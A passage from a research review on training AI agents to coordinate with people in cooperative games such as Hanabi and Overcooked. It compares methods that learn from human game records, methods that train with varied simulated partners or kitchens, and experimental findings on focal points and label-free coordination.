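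In the contest, 21 people played two games with each of seven agents they had never played with before. Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an agent trained with off-belief learning. This is direct evidence that a method with human data can beat one without it in games with people. But Kantack had chosen the twelve factors with help from other players, and these factors included the human habit of using a hint to single out a playable card. Much of Cyclone's information about people was therefore built into its design before any of the 376 decisions were used.

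### Keeping a strong agent close to human play

One weakness of training a best response to a clone is that clones often play worse than the people they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points to Maia, a family of chess programs that imitate players of different strengths. The strongest version, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, appears to play below that level except in very fast games. A clone that only predicts the next move doesn't plan several moves ahead as strong players do.

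The other weakness is that a best response can exploit errors in the clone. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that an unusual hint may happen to make the clone play slightly better, because its training data doesn't determine how it should react. The agent learns to give that hint, but it only confuses a person, who may even stop playing because the partner seems to make no sense.

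To address both problems, researchers let the agent improve on the clone but penalise it for moving too far away. Jacob and colleagues express the goal as

U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected reward of the agent's policy π, and τ is the clone's policy, called the anchor. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The parameter λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for departing from human play. A very large λ reproduces the clone, while λ = 0 produces an agent that maximizes only reward.

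In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues combined clones of human players with a search that looks ahead, and penalized the search for departing from the clone's choices. A moderate penalty improved both playing strength and the prediction of human moves. For the strongest Maia chess clone, adding the search raised the share of human moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the plain clone and still predicted human moves better than it did.

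The 2022 paper by Hu and colleagues applies the idea to Hanabi in three stages. The method first runs repeated searches that stay close to a clone of human play, which produces models of players with different skill levels. An agent then learns a best response to these models, with a penalty for departing from human play. Finally, the agent searches ahead during the game, mainly to avoid disastrous moves in situations it hasn't seen before.

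In a trial with human partners, the agent did better than human experts when each played with strangers of mixed ability, without any warm-up games. In a separate trial with expert partners, it also beat an agent trained as an ordinary best response to a clone of human play. These results strongly support learning from human data where enough records exist. But neither trial compared the agent with a method that uses no human data, so they don't show how much of its success such a method could have matched.

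### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

The most direct comparison of methods with and without human data is a 2025 challenge by Dizdarević and colleagues. It tests the methods in two-player and three-player Hanabi, with human proxies in place of people.

The organisers collected 147,621 games from the website hanab.live, 46,525 of them with three players. They released only 3,079 games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, to encourage methods that need little data. The proxies stay on the organisers' server. Entrants register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games in each setting, so they can't tune an agent to the proxies through repeated attempts.

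#### How the proxies were built

There are four proxies, two for each number of players. Each began as a clone and then practised in self-play with a penalty for drifting away from that clone. Training minimises

L(θ) = (1 − λ) × L_IPPO(θ) + λ × D(π_BC ‖ π_θ)

The terms are as follows:

- θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the proxy's network, and π_θ is the policy they produce.
- L_IPPO is the usual loss of independent PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Minimising it pushes the proxy towards higher scores.
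- π_BC is the original clone, which stays fixed.
- D(π_BC ‖ π_θ) compares the probabilities that the clone and the proxy give to each action after the same history of play.
- λ, between 0 and 1, divides the influence between scoring well and staying close to the clone. The four proxies used values from 0.1 to 0.3.

Suppose in some situation the clone gives a hint 60% of the time and discards 40%. If the proxy does the same, D is 0. If the proxy shifts to 90% and 10%, D rises to 0.31, and at 99% and 1% it reaches 1.18. The penalty grows quickly because the proxy rarely discards where people often do. Jacob and colleagues reverse the order of the two policies, so their version most heavily penalizes actions that people almost never take.

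The organisers also trained a series of two-player agents from one clone, changing only λ. The table gives results for five of them, each of which played 5,000 games with a copy of itself. The original clone predicted 67.4% of human moves.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
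| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

Starting from a clone of human play was not enough to keep the agent playing like a human. With no penalty for departing from the clone, the agent drifted to a strategy that worked with copies of itself but not with the clone. With a very strong penalty, it kept more of the clone's brittleness.

#### How human are they?

Dizdarević and colleagues found that the two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves in games held out from training, 3 and 8 percentage points less than their clones. The person's actual move was among the proxy's four most likely choices 95% of the time. The proxies gave hints on 45% and 48% of the turns when they had a hint token available, compared with 47% for people. They also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played.

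The proxies generally worked well with the clones, but they had begun as copies of those clones, so this mainly shows that the penalty worked. The organisers also reviewed one game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the website's conventions. They describe the mistakes as very humanlike, although one player overlooked the same playable blue 3 on three of its turns in a row.

No people played with the proxies. The organisers call such a test the ultimate validation and leave it to future work. Their checks make it reasonable to treat the proxies as good models of common play on the website, but averages like the hint rate could match those of human play even if a proxy had lost rarer human habits.

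#### Scores with and without human data

The organisers supplied the first entries. The table gives average scores, out of 25, for play with the proxies. Agents that used the released games trained on 1,000 of them in each setting. The last two rows are reference points because they use the full collection.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
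| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play from a clone, with penalty | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 |
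| Human proxies | Full collection | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In the two-player game, off-belief learning beat the best method limited to the released games by 1.63 points, without having seen any human games. This is a serious problem for the view that an agent meant to work with people must learn from them. It also supports the hope behind strict zero-shot coordination, at least for this method, since other-play did far worse.

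The best response to a clone of the full collection scored higher still, at 22.59. So human data can help more than a good general principle if there is enough of it. However, this agent's training partner and the proxies were built from the same games, whereas Carroll and colleagues had split their data. Some of the agent's 1.55-point lead over off-belief learning may come from this overlap.

The comparison also ranks particular trained agents rather than the principles behind them. The off-belief agent's developers supplied it already trained, while the organisers trained most of the others themselves. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions, had a single training run. Another run or a better-tuned network could change the order in the middle of the table.

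Here too, the averages don't show how much scores varied between games. Other-play had a median of 19 in two-player games, so it often cooperated well but sometimes failed completely. The language model DeepSeek-R1 had a median of 0 even when given a description of the conventions, although this nearly doubled its average. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each test, and it dates from early 2025. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models reach the lower quartile of human scores, but they were playing with copies of themselves, so this isn't evidence of how well they would play with the proxies.

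In the challenge's optional second part, agents predict what people did in unseen games, and a lower loss is better. The plain clone trained on the released two-player games had the lowest loss of the entries, 0.86, but also the lowest score as a partner. The best response to that clone had a loss of 10.82 but scored 17 points more as a partner. An agent can evidently predict people well without playing well with them, though the better partner could learn its skill only from a model that predicted people well.

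### What recordings leave out

Human data is tied to the task it came from. Carroll and colleagues collected games and trained agents separately for each kitchen, and in Hanabi even adding a third player required new data. The three-player clones behind the proxies learned from 46,525 games but scored 0 in 66% and 76% of games with copies of themselves. The two-player clones, trained on about twice as many games, scored 0 in 11% and 18%.

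These failures come partly from how clones learn. People usually avoid bad situations or quickly repair them, so few appear in the clones' data. After a mistake, a clone may face a situation that its data doesn't cover, and its next move is then little better than a guess. In one of the organisers' experiments, a three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies. It had learned a good deal about human play, but it needed competent partners to keep it in situations like those in its data. Penalising an agent for deviating from the clone doesn't solve this problem, because in unfamiliar situations the penalty pulls the agent towards the clone's guesses.

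Recordings also contain the habits of particular people. All the games used to build the proxies follow the hanab.live community's own system, the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues note that these are a collection of techniques that players combine rather than a single strategy. The released games are not typical even of the site. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) report that the two-player released games they analysed average 23.45 points, compared with 18.52 in a broader sample from the same site.

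One of the community's conventions is the *finesse*. A player hints at one card, and the partner responds by playing a different card, from a position in the hand that the community has fixed in advance. Fukushima and Puphal examined 193 cases in which a person played a card that had received no hints, right after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Off-belief agents rarely make such plays at any of the five levels tested, and gain much less when they do.

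Perhaps the best argument for human data is that an agent can't tell from the rules of Hanabi which position a community has agreed on, just as a driver can't tell from the layout of a road which side to drive on. The agent has to learn the convention from people or from something they have written.

Copying people may not be enough to learn their conventions, though. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the released games and compared how often its plays failed with what the literal information predicted. One common convention is to play the newest card straight after a colour hint. When the clone did this, it failed 59.9 percentage points less often than predicted, about the same as a level-5 off-belief agent. When the colour hint had pointed to another card, people failed 61.3 points less often than predicted, but the clone failed 5.7 points more often, a result too uncertain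 to distinguish from no benefit. A similar clone of the off-belief agent kept most of that agent's habits, so the training method wasn't generally at fault. The conventions that the human clone lost were rare in the data.

The human clone scored 0 in every game it played with itself, so the researchers measured it with an off-belief partner, which doesn't use the finesse. Even a clone that had learned the convention perfectly would have mistaken some of the partner's ordinary hints for finesses. The test therefore shows that the clone's unusual plays failed with this partner, but it doesn't prove that the clone had forgotten what those plays meant.

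Fukushima and Puphal didn't test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games. They found that clones of off-belief agents improved steadily with more data, so the proxies may well have kept the finesse. If the proxies lost it, the challenge would overstate the performance of off-belief learning, which shares the community's common conventions but not the finesse.

The choice of people matters too. In Kantack's contest, 21 people scored about 4 points more with an agent trained on human decisions than with an off-belief agent. In the challenge, an off-belief agent beat every agent trained on the released games. Both the agents and the partners differed, so we can't say which caused the reversal. But if a casual player who has never heard of a finesse gives a simple hint, an agent that learned from hanab.live might play the wrong card.

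## The case for training with many simulated partners

An agent that learns from recordings may pick up the habits of one community, and each new task needs new recordings. A third approach uses no recordings. Designers train an agent to do well with every member of a *partner population*, a set of simulated partners that play in different ways. They hope that an agent used to enough different partners will also cope with a person. Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked.

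### Fictitious co-play

The best-known method of this kind is *fictitious co-play*. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, describe how they used it at DeepMind:

1. They trained 32 agents in self-play, each with a different random seed. Because the runs were separate, the agents could settle on different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around a kitchen.
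2. They kept three versions of each agent: one from before any training, one from the point where it earned about half its final reward, and one from the end. These stood in for partners with low, medium and high skill, and saving them took no extra training.
3. They froze all 96 versions so that none could learn any further. They then trained a new agent as a best response to the whole set, drawing a partner at random for each game.

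Because only the new agent can change, it has to learn to adapt to its partner. Its memory of the game so far lets it respond to what this particular partner has been doing.

To find out which kind of variety mattered, the researchers removed the two less skilled versions of each agent. They also tried replacing those versions with partners that had different network designs. The table shows the average number of soups the pairs served in a game of 540 timesteps.

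| Test partner | Full method | Finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Practice with 32 experts was not enough, even though they could have had different conventions. Much of the benefit came from partners who played badly. This fits the later finding by Gessler and colleagues that agents in Overcooked often fail because they meet unfamiliar situations, and clumsy partners create many of those. The number of training runs mattered less. With the clone, the pairs served 8.4 soups when the population came from four runs, 10.6 with 32 runs and 10.8 with 128.

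Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online to compare their agent with three others: a self-play agent, an agent from a group of 32 that had all trained with one another, and a best response to a clone of human play, as in the study by Carroll and colleagues. Each person played 20 one-minute games across the five standard layouts, with the agents in random order, and earned 10 cents for every soup. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred.

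People served more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any of the others (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They also preferred it to all the others, though the preference over the agent trained with the human clone was only just significant (p = 0.047). On four of the five layouts it spent more time moving than the other agents, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

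This result was striking in 2021 because a method with no human data had beaten the approach of Carroll and colleagues in the game they had built to argue for it. But the human-data agent was at a disadvantage because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout, far fewer than Carroll and colleagues, and used half of this data to build the clone it trained with. The trial therefore shows that training with a varied population worked better than training with a single clone built from very little data, not that human data is unnecessary.

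### Partners with other preferences

All the partners in fictitious co-play learn to earn the game's reward and differ only in their methods and skill, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem with a kitchen where a soup needs either three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so every partner in the population learned to cook onion soup, and so did the agent trained with them. If a person prefers tomatoes and starts filling a pot with them, the agent adds an onion and spoils the soup.

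More training runs wouldn't help if they all led to onion soup. Yu and colleagues instead gave some partners a hidden reward of their own:

hidden reward = w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + … + wₘ × φₘ

Each φ records whether an event has just happened, such as somebody picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Each w is a weight for how much the partner values that event, and the researchers drew the weights at random. A partner with a large weight on picking up tomatoes will keep fetching them even when onions would earn the team more.

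For each set of weights, the researchers trained a pair of agents, one pursuing the hidden reward and the other pursuing the game's reward. Many of the resulting partners behaved alike, so the researchers kept those whose games differed most in how often each event happened. These partners made up half of a population of 36, and the other half pursued the game's reward. The final agent then trained with all 36 to earn as much of the game's reward as possible.

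Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed way of playing, there is a hidden reward that would make it optimal. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a hidden reward that is always zero makes every way of playing equally optimal. In practice, the method depends on designers listing the events that people care about. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this takes knowledge of the game, so some information about people comes in through the choice of events, much as it did through Kantack's twelve factors in Hanabi.

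The table compares average rewards for the two methods in the tomato kitchen and in a second new layout, Many Orders, which has three pots and also allows both ingredients.

| Partner | Fictitious co-play | Hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Program that only adds tomatoes (tomato kitchen) | 15.6 | 277.9 |
| People who preferred onions (tomato kitchen) | 343.7 | 340.3 |
| People (Many Orders) | 316.8 | 382.5 |

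The researchers wrote the tomato program themselves to represent an extreme preference. The result with this program shows how badly fictitious co-play can fail, but not how often people would make it fail. When people chose onions, the older method did just as well.

The human results come from 60 volunteers, divided among five layouts. They first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then played for the highest score they could get. In free play, they clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden preferences. When they played for points, that agent scored about the same as the others on two of the three onion-only layouts and significantly better on the third, Counter Circuit, so its advantage seems largest in kitchens where people can reasonably work in several ways.

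### Partners with incompatible conventions

Another way to widen a population is to reward its members for being different from each other, but it isn't obvious how to measure the difference. Many methods compare the probabilities partners assign to each action. By that measure, two cooks count as different if they take different routes to the counter, even if they divide the work the same way and a teammate would barely notice the difference.

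Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, use cross-play instead. They count a convention as new if it works well with itself and badly with the conventions they have already found. Their method, CoMeDi, starts with an ordinary self-play agent and adds one convention at a time. To find convention πₙ, it minimises

L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + α × J(πₙ, π*) − β × J_M(πₙ, π*)

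Here J is the average reward as before, and π* is whichever earlier convention works best with πₙ. The first term encourages the new convention to do well with itself, and the second discourages it from doing well with π*. α and β are the weights on the last two terms.

Without the last term, training can produce a fake difference between conventions. Suppose a cook begins each game by putting a plate in an odd place. A partner with the same convention picks it up. If a partner leaves it there, the cook stops working or gets in the way. The cross-play score is then very low, even though partners may make soup the same way under both conventions. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a *handshake*.

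The remedy is *mixed-play*. A training game starts with a random mixture of moves from πₙ and π*, then switches without warning to πₙ playing with itself. J_M is the reward earned after the switch. A cook that stops working whenever the plate hasn't moved will now often lower its own team's reward, so training no longer encourages this habit.

They tested the remedy in a small game in which two players on a beam try to land on the same spot. With no weight on mixed-play (β = 0), a player stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games, which ended the game with a large penalty. With β = 0.5, this never happened, and players using the new convention got a perfect score together. With β = 1, the new convention repeated the first one in 24% of games. Too much weight on mixed-play therefore removes some of the diversity the method is meant to create.

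For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions and trained one agent to play all of them. They recruited 25 people online, who played two 40-second rounds with each of four agents in two kitchens. The table shows the average number of soups per round.

| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
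| Trained with partners that differ in action probabilities | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi also did better than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 soups in Coordination Ring (p = 0.045). The comparison involves only one expert, though Sarkar and colleagues describe the result as surpassing human-level performance. The expert played in person rather than online, with eight people who had already tried all the agents. The result is good evidence that CoMeDi was a capable partner in two small kitchens, but little evidence of how it compares with skilled people in general.

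The researchers also estimated which of the eight conventions each person mostly followed. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people were closest to the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. Yet the self-play agent served the fewest soups with people in that kitchen. Following the most common convention was evidently not enough, perhaps because nobody followed it perfectly. In Cramped Room, 16 people were closest to the fifth convention, eight to the second and one to the sixth, so the extra conventions matched some real differences between people.

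This analysis can't show what the population missed, because it had to match people to one of the eight conventions. In Coordination Ring, more than half of the situations the agent encountered didn't clearly belong to any of them. The CoMeDi agent also had no memory, so it could break a routine it had just established with a person. Sometimes it picked up an onion, expected the person to fetch a plate, and stood still if the person did something else.

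### Partners that are hard to work with

Another problem with a larger population is that an agent trained to maximise its average score can raise it by improving with easy partners while still failing with a few difficult ones. A person who plays like one of the difficult partners doesn't benefit from the higher average.

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called COLE, which builds the population and the final agent together. At each step, every pair of agents plays together, and COLE records their scores. It then estimates each agent's contribution to the group's cooperation using the Shapley value, a standard game-theory method for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. The next agent practises mostly with the worst contributors, then joins the population, and the process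 repeats.

Training for weak partners can apparently make an agent worse with strong ones. The version the researchers chose spent a quarter of its practice with itself and the rest with difficult partners. A version that practised only with difficult partners did better with a clone of human play on some layouts, but often did worse with skilled agents. In one game, it spent about 11 seconds blocking a partner who was carrying a plate to the pot.

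In the human trial, 130 students at a Chinese university each played ten one-minute games across the five standard layouts, five with COLE and five with one of four other agents. The other agents included fictitious co-play and a later version that rewards a population for unpredictable behaviour. The students rated teamwork, the agent's contribution and how well they understood its intentions, then compared their two partners. Li and colleagues report a clear preference for COLE. More than half of the students had never played Overcooked, which makes them a reasonable sample of beginners, though not of the wider public.

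### Training across many kitchens

All these methods vary the partner but keep the kitchen the same. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead varied the kitchen, training one agent in ordinary self-play with a different, randomly generated layout each game. Their generator can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts, and they excluded the five standard ones from training to use them for testing.

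If S(π, p, m) is the average score of agent π with partner p in kitchen m, the methods differ in what they average over:

- Fictitious co-play maximises the average of S(π, p, m) over many partners p, in one kitchen m.
- Cross-environment cooperation, the method of Jha and colleagues, maximises the average of S(π, π, m) over many kitchens m, with the agent as its own partner.

Training in new kitchens can prepare an agent for new partners. In a single kitchen, an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence such as moving to the third square from the left and pressing a button. When the kitchen changes every game, it has to learn what pots and plates are for. Jha and colleagues think it also learns general habits, such as keeping out of its partner's way. The agent also sees a very wide range of situations, so an unusual partner should be less likely to confuse it.

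In tests between agents, those trained with cross-environment cooperation outperformed those trained with fictitious co-play on the five standard kitchens, despite never having trained there. On 100 other new kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents scored zero. They may be able to work with many partners only in the one kitchen where they trained.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people for games in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, with 40 in each kitchen. People scored significantly higher with the cross-environment agent than with fictitious co-play (p < 0.001), even though fictitious co-play had trained in the same kitchen. They scored higher still with E3T, a self-play method that makes one partner behave partly at random and trains the agent to predict its partner's actions. But they rated the cross-environment agent higher than E3T and had the fewest collisions with it. This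 is strong evidence that self-play can produce good partners for people, since the cross-environment agent trained only with itself.

When Jha and colleagues made the first attempt to vary both partners and kitchens, by adding E3T's partly random partner to their training, the score between agents on the standard layouts fell from 130.51 to 28.21. They suspected that the combination needed larger networks and more training.

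### Varying partners and kitchens together

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) successfully combined varied partners with varied environments in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains several partners in self-play across many kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. It then trains a new agent with versions of six of these partners, again across many kitchens.

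The agent also has an extra task, which is to predict what the kitchen will look like after its next action. To get this right, it has to anticipate what its partner will do. Training maximises

J(π) = average of S(π, p, m) over partners p and kitchens m − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the importance of the predictions. When the researchers removed this task, cross-play between agents dropped clearly.

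A simpler foraging game shows why varying the environment alone may not be enough. The game has two goals, and two agents must stop at the same one. When both the goal positions and the partner were new, the cross-environment agent of Jha and colleagues scored about half as much as the combined method. It had learned to find goals in new places, but agents from separate training runs still developed different conventions for choosing which goal to stop at.

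For the human trial, Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people online and assigned each to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Everyone played one game of 200 timesteps with each of six agents, in random order:

- Fictitious co-play.
- The later version of it that rewards unpredictable behaviour.
- CoMeDi.
- PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner.
- Cross-environment cooperation.
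- The new combined method.

People scored significantly higher with the combined method than with any other. They also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. Its lead is more impressive because it had not trained in the kitchens used for the test, while the four methods that trained in a single kitchen had.

The agent also seems to adjust to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot needs one onion and another needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent puts its onion in the second pot and leaves the partner to finish it. With a poorly trained partner, it usually completes the first pot itself, so that at least one soup starts cooking. Zhang and colleagues could estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and for human partners this estimate loosely matched their reported Overcooked experience.

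We don't know how much of the trial's improvement with people came from partner variety, because the combined method differs from cross-environment cooperation in both its varied partners and its prediction task, and people didn't play with a version that lacked the prediction task. The trial also left out E3T, which had scored higher with people than cross-environment cooperation in 2025, so it doesn't establish that the combined method is the best available.

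Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the partners in each population differed in their choice of actions. CoMeDi's partners differed most, with a score of 0.429 compared with 0.299 for the combined method, but the combined method did better with people. So making a population more diverse by this measure doesn't guarantee a better partner for people. As Sarkar and colleagues had argued, differences in actions may not matter to a teammate.

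### How this differs from strict zero-shot coordination

In strict zero-shot coordination, both partners are trained by the same method, which can make them easy to coordinate with. An agent trained with a population has to cope with partners as they are, including bad ones, and may not work especially well even with copies of itself. For example, the version of COLE that practised only with difficult partners scored much lower when paired with a copy of itself than the standard version did.

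Sarkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which two players repeatedly choose left or right without seeing each other's choices. There are two ways to score. The first is for the first player's first move and the second player's last move to both be left, whatever the other moves are. The second is for those two moves to be right and all the rest left. Sarkar and colleagues expect off-belief learning to find the first solution every time, because it is far more likely to work with a partner who moves at random. Agents from separate training runs would then coordinate perfectly with each other, but they would score nothing with a person who had learned the second solution.

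CoMeDi finds both solutions, but the benefit is limited in this game because agents can't see their partner's moves and so can't tell which solution the partner is using. A varied population is most useful when partners reveal their habits early enough for the agent to respond. They usually do in Overcooked, because both cooks can see the whole kitchen.

### Does simulated variety cover what people do?

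Several research groups have found that people prefer agents trained with many simulated partners to ordinary self-play agents, or score higher with them. This shows that simulated partners capture at least some of what matters in working with people. But a population contains only the behaviour that its training method can produce. The onion-soup partners, for example, came from dozens of separate runs that all missed something a person might easily do.

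*PopGen* (2026) gives a similar example with partners that do only part of the job. Some serve soup but never fetch onions, so the agent has to fill the pots. Agents trained with fictitious co-play still concentrate on plates and serving, and do very little when their partner is already doing that work. An agent trained with the paper's more varied population put about five onions in the pots per game. These partners were simple programs rather than people, but a person might also prefer serving to fetching onions.

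Early versions of an agent are also probably poor models of human beginners. An untrained network acts more or less at random, while a person who has never played Overcooked knows what a pot is for and wants to make soup. The person may react slowly, but designers have to build that limit into simulated partners separately. Even if early versions don't resemble people, they may still help by creating unfamiliar situations. This would explain why both clumsy partners and new kitchens help, but it also suggests that the benefit depends on the game.

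*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) used 40 human participants to test another way of producing varied, imperfect simulated partners. The agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which the paper attributes to differences in the participants' experience. Training with a population of simulated partners can therefore improve an agent's play with people without fully preparing it for them.

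Hanabi is a harder test because players have to understand what a hint means, and a population of learning agents has no particular reason to invent the conventions people use. In two-player games with human proxies, fictitious co-play did much worse than off-belief learning. Strouse and colleagues had themselves warned that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population.

It is also unclear whether simulated partners can replace a good collection of human games. After the 2021 trial, Yu, Sarkar, Li, Jha, Zhang and their colleagues all tested their agents with people, but none of these trials included an agent trained on human games. The trials show only that simulated partners have become more useful. Strouse and colleagues suggested combining simulated partners with human data, for instance by training an agent with several different clones of human play. Such a population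 could include both the habits found in recordings and the mistakes and preferences that the recordings miss.

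## Do people share what the formal problem assumes?

An agent trained with a varied population has to be ready for partners who may do almost anything. Strict zero-shot coordination instead assumes that both sides trained with the same method and know exactly which game they are playing, but have no shared names for the game's parts. People don't fit this description well, although how much that matters depends on the game.

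### Names and shared meanings

Suppose two friends lose each other in New York City and can't get in touch. Each has to decide where to go to find the other. The economist Thomas Schelling made puzzles like this famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Any place will do as long as both friends choose it, so the payoffs don't favor one place over another. The friends may still meet if there is a focal point, a place that stands out and that each expects the other to think of.

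*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) studied the idea with pure coordination games, in which every option pays the same and the players only have to match. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) reviews this and later work, and reports that people often succeed in such games when one option has a distinctive label. In one experiment, by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, University of Chicago students chose between the AT&T Building and the Sears Tower, a local landmark. They matched very often when the two choices paid the same, but did no better than chance when each player stood to gain slightly more from a different building. Shared labels therefore seem most useful when players want the same thing, as they do in Hanabi and Overcooked.

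People also seem to use labels deliberately. Faillo and colleagues note that a label with uniquely negative associations often works well as a focal point, even though someone who only had to pick a face, without having to match a partner, might pick a smiling one. Players look for the odd one out because they expect their partner to look for it too. Other-play also looks for an odd one out, but only among the payoffs and rules.

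Hu and colleagues knew of this research and set it aside. They describe zero-shot coordination as a special form of coordination without communication, in which the two sides share no meaningful labels from outside the game. The formal problem therefore excludes the shared labels that help the two friends in New York.

In Hanabi this may do little harm, because other-play ignores only the names of the colours, and people have no obvious reason to treat red differently from blue. It could do far more harm in other games. Suppose the levers in the lever game were numbered, with nine giving a reward of 1.0 and one giving 0.9. Suppose also that 60% of people pull the lever marked "1", which is a 1.0 lever, 20% pull the 0.9 lever, and the other 20% spread evenly over the remaining eight. The table shows the average reward an agent would get with three kinds of partner.

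| Agent's choice | Self-play agent | Other-play agent | Person (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lever marked "1" | 0.11 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The 0.9 lever | 0 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| One of the nine better levers at random | 0.11 | 0 | 0.09 |

Treutlein and colleagues use the first two kinds of partner to distinguish ad hoc teamwork from the strict problem. With the people in this example, the best response is to pull the lever marked "1", which earns more than three times as much as the 0.9 lever that other-play chooses. Guessing among the better levers also does poorly.

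These people would do badly with one another, though, averaging only about 0.40. If they all adopted other-play's rule they would earn 0.90, so the rule is good advice for both players even though it is a bad guess about what either will do. Faillo and colleagues calculate how strong a label has to be before following it is a better rule for both. With two options worth 10 and a third worth 9, each player needs at least a 95% chance of seeing the same one of the 10s as more prominent. An agent that plays with people may still need to take account of a label that falls well short of that threshold.

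### What people do with a similar choice

Faillo and colleagues also tested a game very close to the lever game. They had 126 students at the University of Trento play 18 games with anonymous partners, without learning any results until the end. In each game, a student saw three circles of the same colour and chose one. Both players were paid only if they chose the same circle. In one game, two circles paid €10 to each player and the third paid €9 to each.

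Only 13.5% chose the €9 circle, far fewer than the third expected from random choice. By these figures, an agent that followed other-play and chose the €9 circle would have earned about €1.20 on average when paired with a student, while an agent that picked one of the €10 circles at random would have earned about €4.30.

This is a real problem for the idea that other-play captures how people reason, but guessing is more likely to work in this game than in the original. Players have a fair chance of matching when they guess between two €10 circles, but they will nearly always miss when they guess among nine levers. People might see the appeal of the odd lever more easily when guessing is so unlikely to work.

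People's choices can also depend on what they have just been doing. An earlier study by Bardsley and colleagues, which Faillo and colleagues describe, used games such as one with four options worth 10 and one worth 9. Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, while people in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often. Both groups had played other coordination games in between, and in Amsterdam the focal points in those games had odd-one-out labels. Bardsley and colleagues suspected that this had put players in the habit of looking for whatever was unique. If so, people can find other-play's answer, but they may need a hint to look for something unique.

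### The same training method

The assumption of a shared method raises a problem even before people come into it. Treutlein and colleagues wrote down a precise version of what Hu and colleagues had described informally, which they call the *label-free coordination problem*. It works like this:

1. Each designer receives a copy of the same game with the labels shuffled at random. What one designer knows as action 1 may be action 4 for another.
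2. Each designer trains a whole team on that copy with the agreed method and keeps one of its agents.
3. The agents meet in the original game, after a translation of their policies back into its labels.

The aim is to find the training method σ with the highest average score when every designer uses it. For two players, the score is

U(σ) = E[ J(f₁(π)₁, f₂(ρ)₂) ]

Here π and ρ are the teams that the two designers get by running σ on their own copies. The translations f₁ and f₂ put these teams back into the original labels. The subscripts outside the brackets pick the first player from one team and the second player from the other. E averages the reward J over all shufflings and training runs.

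Other-play isn't always the best method for this problem, because incompatible policies can tie for its top score. Treutlein and colleagues show this in a game with two rounds and two levers. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

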